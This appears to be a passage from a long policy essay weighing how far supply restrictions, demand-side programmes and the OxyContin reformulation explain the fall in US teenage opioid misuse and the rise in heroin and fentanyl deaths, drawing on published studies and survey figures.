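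Optional databases did not reduce any measure of misuse. Where doctors had to check the database, the share of patients taking any opioid fell by 2.4 percent. Among those who took opioids, the share with five or more prescribers in six months fell by 8 percent, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by 16 percent. These are relative changes to small numbers. Only 2.3 percent of opioid takers had five or more prescribers, so an 8 percent reduction lowers that share to about 2.1 percent. Laws that required a check on every patient reduced excessive quantities more than laws that required one only when a doctor was suspicious. Buchmueller and Carey also checked statins and antidepressants and found no change in their use.

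Opioid poisonings did not fall significantly, which is surprising because half the patients who were ever poisoned had at some point met the test for doctor shopping, compared with 18 percent of the rest. Poisonings are rare, so the study could have missed a modest reduction. Some patients may also have found pills elsewhere. Buchmueller and Carey found weak evidence that patients in states with compulsory checks got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, whose databases were separate. They also cite another team's work linking compulsory checks to fewer overdose deaths, so it is still unclear whether the checks reduce poisonings.

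We can learn little about teenagers from Medicare patients, but Neumark and Savych, in *Effects of Opioid-Related Policies on Opioid Utilization, Nature of Medical Care*, also found that compulsory database checks reduced opioid use among people with work injuries. These checks could reduce teenage misuse only indirectly, by leaving fewer pills in homes.

### Hydrocodone's move to Schedule II

On 6 October 2014 the DEA moved Vicodin and other hydrocodone combinations from Schedule III to Schedule II. Pharmacists could no longer refill prescriptions for these drugs, so a patient who wanted more needed a new prescription. Pharmacies had filled 136 million hydrocodone prescriptions in 2013, according to *Dramatic Drop in Hydrocodone Combo Prescriptions After DEA Rescheduling* (Mezher, 2016).

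Christopher Jones and colleagues used a national pharmacy database to compare the twelve months before the DEA tightened restrictions on hydrocodone combination products with the twelve months after. In a summary of the study, *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products Substantially Reduced the Number*, the physician Alexander Walley (2016) reports that hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 22 percent and tablets by 16 percent. Prescriptions for other opioid combinations rose by 4.9 percent, too little to offset the reduction. Walley notes that the study did not cover opioids sold on their own or measure addiction or overdose.

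The number of tablets fell less than the number of prescriptions, so the average prescription must have grown. Doctors may have wanted to spare patients a second visit. After one common group of operations, first prescriptions grew by the equivalent of about seven tablets, while the total over 30 days did not change significantly.

*Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* models the trend before the new rule, which helps separate the rule's effect from an existing decline in a way that a simple comparison of two years can't. Hydrocodone use among breast cancer patients was already falling, dropped sharply when the rule took effect, and then kept falling at about the same rate as before. The sharp drop is good evidence that the rule reduced prescribing. But long-term use did not change significantly, so the patients at most risk of dependence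 may have been the least affected.

There is no comparable evidence on misuse. More than half of the fall in twelfth graders' Vicodin misuse between 2009 and 2017 had already happened by spring 2013, well before the DEA rescheduled the drug. Rescheduling therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have helped to sustain it.

### The 2016 guideline and the production quotas

In March 2016 the CDC published advice for primary care doctors on treating chronic pain. It recommended trying other treatments first, starting opioids at the lowest effective dose, and avoiding more than the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day unless the doctor could justify it. For sudden pain, such as after an injury, the CDC advised that three days' supply would often be enough and more than seven would rarely be needed.

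The guideline was voluntary and excluded patients in active cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care, though prescribing may have fallen for them too. *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management in End-of-Life Lung Cancer* cites several studies in which opioid prescribing declined faster after 2016, and suggests that prescribers also applied the advice to the excluded patients. Dispensing had peaked four years before the guideline, so the guideline can at most have sped up an existing decline.

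Many states turned the advice on short first prescriptions into law. Neumark and Savych found that such limits had little effect on whether injured workers received opioids, but reduced the amount used by those who did. This finding covers only patients' medical use and doesn't show whether fewer pills reached other people.

Of the supply measures, production quotas have the weakest evidence of having caused the decline. A quota reduces supply only if it is lower than the amount manufacturers would otherwise make. Dispensing had been falling for years before the first cut, in 2017. The DEA said in October 2016 that the 2017 reductions mostly removed a 25 percent buffer it had added since 2013 to guard against shortages. The first cut therefore looks more like a response to lower demand from pharmacies than a cause of it. Later cuts could have had more effect, and complaints about pharmacies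 running out suggest that some patients think they did.

### The cost to patients in pain

Many doctors responded to the new rules by reducing the doses of patients who had taken opioids for years, a process called tapering. In *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (JAMA, 2021), Alicia Agnoli and colleagues followed 113,618 patients who had been on a stable, fairly high dose for a year. They counted a patient as tapered if the average daily dose fell by at least 15 percent. After tapering, patients had 9.3 hospital or emergency visits for overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 without tapering. For depression, anxiety or attempted suicide, the rates were 7.6 with tapering and 3.3 without.

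The study does not prove that tapering caused the harm. Doctors may taper patients who show signs of addiction or worsening health, and these patients would have had more crises anyway. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but insurance claims do not record everything a doctor notices. Faster dose reductions were associated with higher rates of both kinds of crisis, as one would expect if tapering itself were dangerous.

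In April 2019 the Food and Drug Administration warned of withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among patients whose doctors had stopped their opioids suddenly or cut the dose too fast. The same month, the three researchers who had led the writing of the CDC guideline wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that insurers, pharmacies and others had misapplied it by treating its dose thresholds as fixed limits. In November 2022 the CDC revised the guideline and removed the specific thresholds from its main recommendations. It told doctors not to apply the advice rigidly, and to avoid stopping opioids abruptly unless the patient's life was in danger.

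Studies of cancer patients found milder effects. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* found that hydrocodone use among older women with early breast cancer fell from about 55 to nearly 40 percent after the 2014 rule, while use of other opioids rose from about 43 to 50 percent. Many patients apparently got a different opioid instead of going without. *Pain-Related Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations Following Hydrocodone Rescheduling*, a 2026 study of older adults with advanced lung cancer, found that visits recorded specifically as cancer pain rose modestly after the rule, but the broader measures of pain-related visits did not.

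Critics add that the restrictions came after illicit opioids had become the main danger. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* divides the crisis into a prescription period up to 2011 and an illicit one from 2012. By 2019 prescription opioids accounted for only 27 percent of opioid deaths. On this view, patients in pain suffered under limits that could do little to prevent most of the deaths.

Defenders of the restrictions can reply that current deaths partly reflect earlier prescribing, and that a patient who never starts on opioids never has to taper. They can also say, as the guideline's writers did, that others misapplied the advice. That is fair to the text, but doctors who fear losing their licences will predictably overreact to official thresholds, and a fair account of the policy has to include that overreaction. The defenders' best evidence shows that a well-aimed measure need not hurt patients.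 In the states that made database checks compulsory, Buchmueller and Carey found that cancer patients were no less likely to receive large quantities of opioids, and that their rate of poisoning fell.

This reply works better for some measures than for others. Early restriction in the triplicate states reduced both the supply and the misuse of OxyContin without cutting off existing users, although Alpert and colleagues did not estimate how much pain went untreated. Compulsory checks reduced doctor shopping, and Florida's raids probably reduced deaths. For the rescheduling of hydrocodone and the 2016 guideline, the evidence shows a fall in dispensing but not in misuse, and it is doubtful that the quotas reduced even dispensing. Someone who defends these three measures is asking patients to accept a burden for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

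## Reducing demand, and telling its effect from that of supply

Reduced supply probably explains between a quarter and two thirds of the fall in teenage opioid misuse from 2010 to 2017. The range is wide because teenagers were losing interest in several drugs at once, and because a shortage of pills also leaves fewer people wanting them later. Schools, campaigns and treatment services tried to reduce demand directly, but they seem to have contributed less than a broader change in teenage life.

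### School and family programmes

Drug prevention programmes usually teach whole classes of pupils aged about 11 to 14. Researchers call these programmes universal because they include pupils who show no sign of taking drugs. They aim to change behaviour more than to teach facts. Teenagers may try drugs to fit in with friends, assert their independence from parents or cope with unhappiness, and the lessons try to prepare them for those pressures.

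In *Preventing opioid misuse and addiction*, the drug-policy researchers Caulkins and Humphreys (2020) conclude that universal school programmes will probably remain only modestly effective against the opioid crisis. Few rigorous evaluations exist, and most of the widely used programmes do little to reduce drug use. Early versions of DARE, which police officers taught, did not work. Even the best-tested programmes have small effects, but they can still be worth funding because they cost so little and addiction does so much damage.

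Their main reason for expecting so little is that most people who become addicted to opioids start as adults, often on a doctor's instructions. About 38 percent of American adults receive an opioid prescription each year. Among adults new to the drugs, almost 5 percent are diagnosed with opioid use disorder, the medical term for addiction, within four years of their first prescription. School lessons can't do much to prevent addiction that starts this way. That limits their effect on the epidemic as a whole, but it doesn't show that they fail with teenagers.

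Some trials suggest that prevention programmes can work. Caulkins and Humphreys cite randomised trials, including those that Spoth and colleagues reported in 2013, in which universal programmes reduced the misuse of prescription drugs. The National Academies explain that random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the programme. Researchers cannot randomly assign states to a production quota. In this respect, the evidence for the best prevention programmes is stronger than the evidence for any of the supply measures, although the effects are small.

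Successful programmes are also rare. *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment* (Nairn, Audet and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier reviews found only two programmes that had reduced young people's use of prescription opioids. One was PROSPER, in which local teams choose and run tested programmes for families and schools. The other tailored its help to pupils' personalities. Nairn and colleagues searched for studies published from 2013 to 2021 and found 21, most of them about treating young people who were already addicted. Two were randomised trials of early help delivered by computer, one with 84 young people in Taiwan and the other with 236 American teenagers from sexual minorities. Neither programme dealt specifically with opioids.

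An effective programme would have had to reach most American pupils at about the same time to halve misuse across the country. The programmes that reached large numbers were mostly weak. School prevention may have helped in some places, but it is an unlikely cause of the national decline.

### Campaigns and treatment

Media campaigns against illegal drugs have generally had little success, according to Caulkins and Humphreys. The Michigan survey's full report, Monitoring the Future (2025), describes a likely exception. In 1995 the Partnership for a Drug-Free America began a campaign against inhalants, which are household products such as glue that people sniff to get high. The share of tenth graders who saw great risk in trying inhalants rose from 41.6 percent that year to 47.2 percent the next, and use fell in all three grades surveyed. Inhalants are cheap, legal and already in most homes,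 so a shortage can't have caused the fall. The campaign had no comparison group, but perceptions of most other drugs had not yet begun to change, which makes the campaign a plausible cause.

Opioid campaigns are harder to classify. Utah's "Use only as directed" campaign told people to keep their medicines locked up. If a parent follows this advice, a teenager in the house may want the pills as much as before but be unable to reach them, so a successful campaign of this kind would show up in the survey as lower availability. Officials would still naturally count it as demand reduction, because it works by persuasion.

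Treatment reduces demand among people already addicted. Methadone and buprenorphine are themselves opioids, but they act for a long time and prevent withdrawal and craving, so a patient on a steady dose has less reason to buy heroin or pills. Caulkins and Humphreys say that the treatment does not cure addiction but is cost-effective.

Treatment can hardly explain the decline in teenage misuse, because few of these pupils would have needed it. In 2017, fewer than half of the twelfth graders who had misused an opioid in the past year had done so in the past month. There is also little research on treating young people. The three randomised trials of medication in Nairn and colleagues' review enrolled 70, 87 and 80 people.

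For adults, treatment matters much more, but even a large expansion would take years to bring deaths down. The National Academies expected deaths to keep climbing for some time even if the country expanded treatment at once, and pointed to follow-up studies in which about a third of people treated for heroin addiction died prematurely.

### Timing

If reduced supply caused the fall in misuse, supply should have fallen first. But teenage misuse began its sustained decline around 2009, two or three years before national dispensing peaked in 2012. Comparing the two peaks makes the evidence against the supply explanation look stronger than it is, because misuse peaked between 2003 and 2005 but stayed almost level until its sustained decline began.

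About 36 percent of the fall in twelfth graders' opioid misuse from 2010 to 2017 had happened by the 2013 survey, before lower national dispensing could have had any effect. Lower dispensing can therefore explain at most the other 64 percent.

Misuse declined faster after dispensing began to fall, by about 12 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, compared with about 7 percent a year from 2010 to 2013. The 2014 survey, the first to cover mainly the months after dispensing peaked, recorded misuse at 6.1 percent, one percentage point lower than the year before, according to CADCA (2014), an American network of anti-drug coalitions. The yearly decline in Vicodin misuse also rose, from about 13 to 22 percent. The decline in OxyContin misuse slowed from about 11 to 7 percent a year, perhaps because the crush-resistant tablet had already had most of its effect.

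Judging by timing alone, something other than national dispensing started the decline, and falling dispensing may then have accelerated it. Supply could still have started the decline if the national rate is too crude to show when supply first tightened. Police were raiding Florida's pill mills in 2010 and 2011, and doctors may have become careful with teenagers before they did with other patients. But the raids closed clinics in one state, and nobody has shown that prescribing to teenagers fell early enough.

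### Attitudes

The Michigan researchers ask pupils how risky each drug is and how easy it would be to get, partly to separate demand from supply. When use falls, the cause is probably greater fear of the drug if perceived risk has risen, or scarcity if perceived availability has fallen and attitudes have stayed the same.

Monitoring the Future applies this reasoning to several earlier declines. The table compares two of them with the decline in opioid misuse, using figures for twelfth graders. Perceived risk is the percentage who saw great risk in trying the drug once or twice. The figures for LSD use come from Slate.

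| Drug and period | Past-year use | Perceived risk | Perceived availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, 1986–1991 | Fell by about three quarters | 33.5 → 59.4 | 51.5 → 51.0 |
| LSD, 2001–2003 | 6.6 → 1.9 | 33.2 → 36.2 | 44.7 → 33.6 |
| Prescription opioids, 2010–2017 | 8.7 → 4.2 | 40.4 → 42.0 | 54.2 → 35.8 |

Cocaine is the clearest case of falling demand. Its perceived risk rose by 14 points in 1987 alone, while the drug kept getting slightly easier to obtain until 1989. The pattern for cannabis was similar. The share of twelfth graders who saw great risk in regular use rose from 35 percent in 1978 to 77 percent in 1992, and use fell to a historic low, although more than four in five still said the drug was easy to get.

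The researchers conclude that a sudden drop in availability probably caused the sharp fall in LSD use after 2001. They think some teenagers had switched from LSD to ecstasy before then, but ecstasy use was also falling after 2001. Attitudes had not changed enough to explain the drop.

The decline in opioid misuse looks much more like the decline in LSD use than the decline in cocaine use. Between 2010 and 2017, perceived availability of opioids fell by a third, while the share who saw great risk in trying them rose by less than two points and the share who saw great risk in regular use fell from 74.9 to 70.8 percent. Among tenth graders, the share who saw great risk in taking OxyContin occasionally fell from 48.3 percent in 2012 to 41.3 percent in 2017, and for Vicodin it fell from 40.3 to 32.0 percent. Any campaign to convince teenagers that these pills were dangerous had little visible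 effect on their beliefs.

Cocaine use collapsed in the late 1980s, but teenagers did not report that the drug had become harder to get. A fall in use therefore doesn't always make a drug seem scarce, which weakens the objection to the supply explanation that teenagers may call a drug hard to get merely because their friends have stopped taking it. The objection may still hold in some cases, because cocaine and heroin also came to seem harder to get after 2010, and new controls on prescription opioids could not have restricted either.

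The larger weakness of this test is that demand can fall without any rise in perceived risk. Past-year drinking among twelfth graders fell from 75 percent in 1997 to 41 percent in 2025. In both years, about a quarter saw great risk in having one or two drinks nearly every day, and in 2025 three quarters still thought alcohol was easy to get. Teenagers seem to have lost interest in drinking for reasons that the questions about risk and availability don't measure.

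Perceived risk has also become a worse predictor of cannabis use. The share of twelfth graders who saw great risk in regular use fell from 52.4 percent in 2009 to 29.0 percent in 2017. If the survey's earlier pattern had held, use would have risen sharply, but it barely changed. Some other influence was holding cannabis use down, and it could also have been reducing opioid misuse. The flat figures for opioid risk are therefore evidence against one demand explanation, that teenagers became more afraid of the pills, but they do not rule out another, a general loss of interest in drugs.

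The figures for the perceived risk of prescription opioids, like the comparable figures for availability, start only in 2010, so they can't show what teenagers believed before the decline.

### Comparison drugs

Teenagers also used less of other substances over the same period, including some that nobody had made scarcer. Drinking fell, and heavy smoking (half a pack a day or more) is down by more than 90 percent from its peak in all three grades. In Monitoring the Future, the share of twelfth graders who had used any illicit drug other than cannabis fell from 22 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2023, although that measure includes prescription opioids, so part of the fall is the decline in opioid misuse itself.

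Douglas Smith of the University of Illinois offers one explanation in WFEA's *Teen drug use remains low but survey finds small rise*. Earlier generations met their friends in the woods or at parties without parents, and drank there, but teenagers can now spend time with friends online without taking anything. If he is right, many pupils were never in a situation where someone might have offered them a pill.

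A general change of this kind fits the timing of the opioid decline poorly. Drinking and smoking began to fall in the late 1990s, but opioid misuse was still rising then and stayed high for most of the next decade. Cannabis use hardly changed between 2000 and 2020. Misuse of prescription stimulants climbed from 2009 to 2013, when opioid misuse was beginning to drop. Stimulants are an especially good comparison because teenagers get them much as they get opioids, from their own prescriptions or from friends. If teenagers had just stopped sharing pills, stimulant misuse should have fallen too.

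Smoking also shows how hard it can be to attribute a decline to supply or demand measures alone. The Michigan researchers think that several measures contributed, including higher prices, advertising campaigns, the end of the Joe Camel cartoon advertisements and efforts to stop shops selling to minors. Perceived risk rose before smoking fell in the late 1990s, and they believe it contributed to the fall. But later increases in perceived risk were too small to explain how much further smoking fell. Tighter laws between 1984 and 1992 had made little difference, and the researchers conclude that success required a concerted national effort that combined many measures.

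The drop in 2021 is a much better example of a general change. Use of alcohol, cannabis, nicotine and prescription drugs fell during the first year of the pandemic, and no drug law could have caused all of those declines. The share of twelfth graders who thought opioids were easy to get fell from 30.9 percent in 2019 (among those who answered on tablets) to 18.7 percent in 2021, while perceived risk rose by only a point.

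When schools closed, pupils lost contact with friends who might have supplied the drug and with friends around whom they might have wanted it. Yet use stayed low after schools reopened. Monitoring the Future suggests that the closures may have broken up groups of friends who encouraged drug use and disrupted their recruitment of younger pupils. If so, a temporary loss of access led to a lasting fall in demand.

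### Place

If supply was the cause, misuse should have fallen most where supply fell most. This could be the strongest of the four tests, because a change in teenage culture should affect neighbouring states about equally. But most studies that compare places measure prescriptions, poisonings or deaths rather than misuse, and they cover mainly adults.

The results mostly suggest that restricting supply reduced misuse. OxyContin misuse was lower in the states that had triplicate prescription forms when the drug was launched. Caulkins and Humphreys cite a study which found that after Arkansas and Kentucky moved tramadol, a weaker opioid, into a stricter legal category, tramadol poisonings fell there compared with two states that had made no change. In Texas, reports of hydrocodone exposure to poison centres fell after the DEA rescheduled the drug, but reports of codeine, oxycodone and tramadol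 rose, so some people evidently replaced one opioid with another.

Laws that limit the length of a first prescription had mixed results. An evaluation across all states found no effect on the amount of opioids prescribed. New Jersey combined a five-day limit with an electronic alert to doctors who exceeded it, and the dose per prescription there fell 22 percent more than in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The alert may explain why New Jersey's result differed. Neither study shows what happened to misuse.

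Comparisons between places can mislead. The National Academies warn that a state may adopt a policy because its problem is getting worse, which can make a useful policy look harmful. A policy's effects can also cross borders. Florida's pill mills supplied much of the south-eastern United States, so closing them probably reduced supply in neighbouring states too. A study that compares Florida with one of those states would then underestimate the effect of the closures.

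Ontario provides a rough comparison for teenagers. Nairn and colleagues report that about 11 percent of Ontario pupils in grades 7 to 12 used prescription opioids non-medically, and that Canadian surveys suggest little change since 2013. American misuse fell by about two fifths between 2013 and 2017. If a new way of socialising had caused the whole American decline, Canada would probably have seen a similar one, since its teenagers had the same phones. But the surveys differ in their questions and age groups, so this is weak evidence at most.

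For teenagers, the closest thing to a direct test of supply's effect is a comparison between homes. Nairn and colleagues cite a study in which young people were at risk of overdose if they lived with a relative who had an opioid prescription. They also report that 40 percent of Canadian students who had taken a prescription opioid got it from a parent. Some of the difference between homes may come from illness, poverty or a family history of addiction, but the finding is consistent with teenagers taking pills partly because they are available at home.

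### How supply creates demand

These tests treat supply and demand as separate causes, but each affects the other. Most people would not look for a drug they had never tried. A teenager who finds leftover tablets at home may try one, like it, and later look for more, so a smaller first prescription can prevent demand years later.

Caulkins and Humphreys cite an estimate from the campaign Plan Against Pain that surgery alone leaves 3.3 billion unused opioid pills in American homes each year. Reducing this surplus need not leave patients in pain. In one study, a health system lowered the default number of pills in its electronic prescribing software from 30 to 12. Doctors could still change the number, but the share of operations followed by a 30-pill prescription fell by two thirds, and no more patients than before asked for a refill.

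Prescription opioids also spread in a way that heroin did not. A person who used heroin might introduce friends to it, which Caulkins and Humphreys call a contagious spread of demand, but could not produce more of the drug. A person addicted to pills can get extra prescriptions by fraud and sell some of the tablets. Buyers may become addicted and do the same, so supply becomes contagious too. The National Academies compare this to an infectious disease, where the number of cases one vaccination prevents depends on how many other people are infected or vaccinated.

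The same loop means that reducing demand can reduce supply. A patient who does well on methadone no longer needs to visit five doctors and no longer has spare pills to sell. It also means that the shares of credit given to the two causes need not add up to 100 percent. If a teenager would have taken a pill only because it was in the cupboard and a friend suggested it, removing either the pill or the suggestion would have prevented the misuse, so each could fairly be given full credit.

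### What policy models predict

Researchers use models to estimate effects that take too long, or depend on too many other changes, to appear in a simple comparison. The models simulate people starting to use opioids, becoming addicted, switching drugs, recovering or dying. The results depend heavily on how many people researchers assume will switch to heroin when pills become harder to get or misuse.

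Pitt, Humphreys and Brandeau (2018) built one such model. According to Caulkins and Humphreys, it predicts that replacing ordinary opioids with abuse-deterrent versions would slightly increase opioid deaths for about five years, because some people already addicted would switch to heroin. For later years, it predicts a larger net saving of lives, because fewer new patients would become addicted. Caulkins and Humphreys also support the view that preventing first use reduces overdose deaths over time, citing Chen and colleagues (2019), who modelled the prevention of prescription opioid misuse.

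A simple calculation shows why the benefit comes slowly. Suppose that the number of addicted people is steady, that addiction lasts T years on average, and that a policy suddenly halves the number of new cases. If people leave addiction at a constant rate, then after t years the number still addicted, as a fraction of the original number, is

½ + ½e^(−t/T).

The National Academies put T at 10 to 20 years. Five years after a policy halved new addiction, the number of addicted people would have fallen by about 20 percent if T is 10 and 11 percent if T is 20. Deaths would fall by the same proportions if the risk of death per addicted person stayed the same. The policy could therefore look like a failure for years, especially if drugs became more dangerous in the meantime.

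In 2017, the National Academies knew of no model that included all the main supply, demand and harm-reduction measures, so they did not rank the measures. Later models are useful for estimating when benefits and harms are likely to arrive, but they can't establish what caused the fall in teenage misuse because they rely on assumptions about how each policy affects first use.

### How much of the fall supply can explain

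Comparison with other misused medicines gives a rough estimate of how much of the decline in teenagers' opioid misuse was specific to opioids. Opioid misuse among twelfth graders fell by 52 percent between 2010 and 2017. If it would otherwise have fallen as much as sedative misuse did (40 percent), about a quarter of its decline was specific to opioids. If it would have fallen only as much as tranquilliser misuse did (16 percent), the share was about two thirds.

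Reduced supply is the most likely explanation for the part of the decline specific to opioids, since teenagers did not come to see opioids as more dangerous. The upper figure is also consistent with the timing limit, under which lower dispensing can account for at most 64 percent of the decline. Both estimates of supply's share could be too low. Doctors may also have become more careful about prescribing sedatives, in which case reduced supply caused some of the general decline too, and the timing limit leaves out any local shortages before 2012. Both estimates could also be too high if opioids went out of fashion for reasons the survey did not cover.

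The most reasonable guess seems to be that reduced supply caused a third to a half of the fall in misuse up to 2017. This supports a weak version of the second premise, that reduced supply caused much of the fall, but not the claim that it caused most of it. The pandemic explains the further drop in 2021 far better than any restriction on prescribing does.

The case for supply measures is stronger for adults, at least for new addiction to prescription opioids. Many adults first take these drugs because a doctor prescribes them, so more cautious prescribing prevents that exposure. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, trained its staff, monitored their prescribing and expanded other treatments for pain. Caulkins and Humphreys report that the number of its patients receiving an opioid each quarter fell by 25 percent in three years.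 More than 90 percent of the reduction in long-term use came from fewer patients starting it, rather than from taking existing long-term patients off the drugs.

The programme was not tested in a randomised trial, and it gave patients alternatives as well as fewer pills. But its results, together with the evidence from the triplicate states, make reduced supply the most likely main cause of any fall in new prescription addiction among adults. Reducing supply does much less for adults who are already addicted. They need treatment, and may turn to heroin if they lose their pills without getting it.

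## Reformulated OxyContin and the move to heroin and fentanyl

In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced all the OxyContin tablets it sold in the United States with a version that was harder to misuse. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but total overdose deaths did not, and by 2017 they may have been far higher than without the change. For adults, then, the third premise (that total harm fell) looks false for the reformulation, at least over its first seven years. It is more plausible for teenagers, most of whom were not dependent on opioids and had little reason to look for a replacement.

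### A new tablet for the same patients

The Food and Drug Administration approved the new tablet in April 2010. Purdue stopped shipping the old one on 5 August and shipped the new one from 9 August, without public notice, according to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018). The price did not change, and patients who swallowed the new tablet whole got the same drug as before.

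Anyone with a prescription could still get OxyContin, so the reformulation was closer to an AI model refusing a request than to a limit on who can use the model. Economists still treat it as a cut in supply, because the easily misused version soon disappeared from pharmacies. That is reasonable for a study of substitution, because people who wanted the old effect had to give up, get round the change or find another drug, which are much the same options people have when their doctors stop prescribing.

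The protection was only partial, because people could still swallow too many tablets and some users got round it. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (2025), which covers Canada's debate over making such tablets compulsory, notes that most misuse and most Canadian opioid deaths did not involve tampering with the tablet. Oxycodone from other manufacturers also stayed on sale in its old form. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) reports that Purdue was the only company making abuse-deterrent oxycodone until 2016.

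### Misuse of OxyContin fell

Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent in the four years after the reformulation, according to the American Economic Association's *The heroin balloon* (2018). The effect on young people seems to have been at least as large. Nairn and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and Coplan that tracked new misuse through a household survey of about 600,000 people. Among people aged 12 to 21, new misuse of OxyContin fell by half between 2010 and 2012, while new misuse of other opioids showed no such fall.

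That contrast is the best evidence that the new tablet caused the drop, since a general loss of interest in pills should have reduced misuse of other opioids too. But Coplan was an executive at Purdue. Also, in the Michigan school survey, misuse of Vicodin, which had not been reformulated, fell at least as fast as misuse of OxyContin. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because one measures new misuse and the other measures past-year misuse, which should respond more slowly. Still, the wider decline probably explains some of the halving.

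### Heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common

The heroin death rate in the United States hardly changed in the decade before 2010, then rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2017; journal version 2018) tested whether the reformulation was responsible by comparing states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before 2010. If the reformulation was the cause, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most misuse, because more people there would have had a reason to switch to heroin.

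Heroin deaths rose more after the 2010 reformulation in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher. Before 2010, the level and trend of heroin deaths were nearly identical in states with high and low misuse, but they diverged in the first year after the change. For each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, a state's misuse rate fell by a further 0.8 points, and it had 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. That is about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse removed. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the reformulation could explain as much as 80 percent of the national rise in heroin deaths.

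Other explanations fit the pattern less well. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, as it should have if other policies of the period had caused the rise, since most of them targeted all opioids. Leaving out Florida, where the police were closing pill mills, made little difference to the results. Falling heroin prices were also unrelated to earlier OxyContin misuse.

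Deaths from oxycodone, hydrocodone and similar drugs seem to have fallen in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, by 2.4 per 100,000 for each percentage point of misuse, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The decrease is almost as large as the increase in heroin deaths, and Alpert and colleagues found no net reduction in overdose deaths.

Evans and colleagues fitted one curve to the months before a possible turning point and another to the months after it. They repeated this for every date from 2009 to 2011 and chose the date at which the trend changed most clearly. For heroin deaths, that date was September 2010, the month after the switch to reformulated OxyContin. Shipments of oxycodone stopped rising in the third quarter of 2010, and shipments of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed no significant downturn then.

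The match is closer than one would expect. Pharmacies presumably still had old tablets to sell in September, and Evans and colleagues themselves say that people who die of heroin do so on average five to ten years after they first use it. A search for a single turning point will also produce one month even if the change was gradual. Zhang and Guth, who used yearly figures, found no statistically significant increase linked to earlier opioid exposure until 2012. The timing is good evidence that the market changed in late 2010 or soon after, but the exact month deserves less weight.

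Their comparison between states better shows when substitution happens. They grouped states by how much oxycodone each received in 2008 and 2009 and by how many heroin deaths each had, which they used as a sign of how easy heroin was to find. After the reformulation, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in three of the four groups, but slightly faster in the group with both a lot of oxycodone and a lot of heroin. In states with a lot of oxycodone but little heroin, the reformulation may well have saved lives in the short run.

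Evans and colleagues write in their summary that each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Their national test supports a weaker claim, because it showed no significant change in the trend of combined heroin and opioid deaths. That result is consistent with one-for-one replacement, but also with a modest reduction in total deaths.

### How the illegal market grew

Both studies end too early to show what happened after fentanyl arrived. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017. They found that the link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths grew stronger until 2016, although they had expected it to weaken because fewer people should have been starting on OxyContin.

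Deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids later followed the same geographic pattern. In 2013 they began to rise faster in states that had more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation. Cocaine deaths followed later, and nearly all the additional ones also involved a synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula infer that the reformulation gave illegal sellers many new customers, that sellers met the demand by adding fentanyl to heroin as a cheap filler, and that fentanyl then spread into other drugs. If they are right, some of the people who died had never misused OxyContin.

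The standard deviation in states' earlier rates of OxyContin misuse was only about a quarter of a percentage point, but a state that far above the average had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 in 2017 than the average state because of the reformulation. Powell and Pacula estimate that, nationally, the reformulation added 1.7 deaths per 100,000 in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling the 2017 rate they would otherwise have expected.

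The national figure is much less certain than the comparison between states because, like the largest estimate in the triplicate study, it extrapolates from such a comparison to a hypothetical country without OxyContin misuse. Fentanyl may also have reached some regions first for reasons unrelated to Purdue. Heroin in the eastern states was mostly a white powder, which is easier to mix with fentanyl than the black tar heroin common in the west. However, Powell and Pacula found that neighbouring states often had very different rates of OxyContin misuse, so their comparison is not simply between east and west.

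They also tested whether the result could be due to chance by randomly reassigning the misuse rates among the states 999 times. For heroin, synthetic opioids, cocaine and overdose deaths overall, the real link was stronger than all but a few of the random ones.

### The case that generic oxycodone mattered more

Zhang and Guth argue that earlier researchers overlooked the most obvious substitute for OxyContin, other oxycodone products. They used DEA records of every pain pill sold from 2006 to 2014, which a court released at The Washington Post's request. Purdue lost its patent in 2004, and by 2006 other companies' oxycodone outsold OxyContin by more than three to one, adjusted for strength. OxyContin made up 3 percent of oxycodone tablets but about 20 percent of oxycodone by strength.

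Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas, which let them control for differences between states' laws. Where OxyContin misuse had been high, OxyContin sales fell after the reformulation and sales of other oxycodone rose. The increase offset 55 percent of the drop by one method and 68 percent by another. Once Zhang and Guth controlled for generic oxycodone, heroin deaths rose faster in areas with high exposure to generics, but not in areas with high exposure to OxyContin. When they left generics out of the calculation, they found, as earlier studies had, that heroin deaths seemed to rise faster because of exposure to OxyContin.

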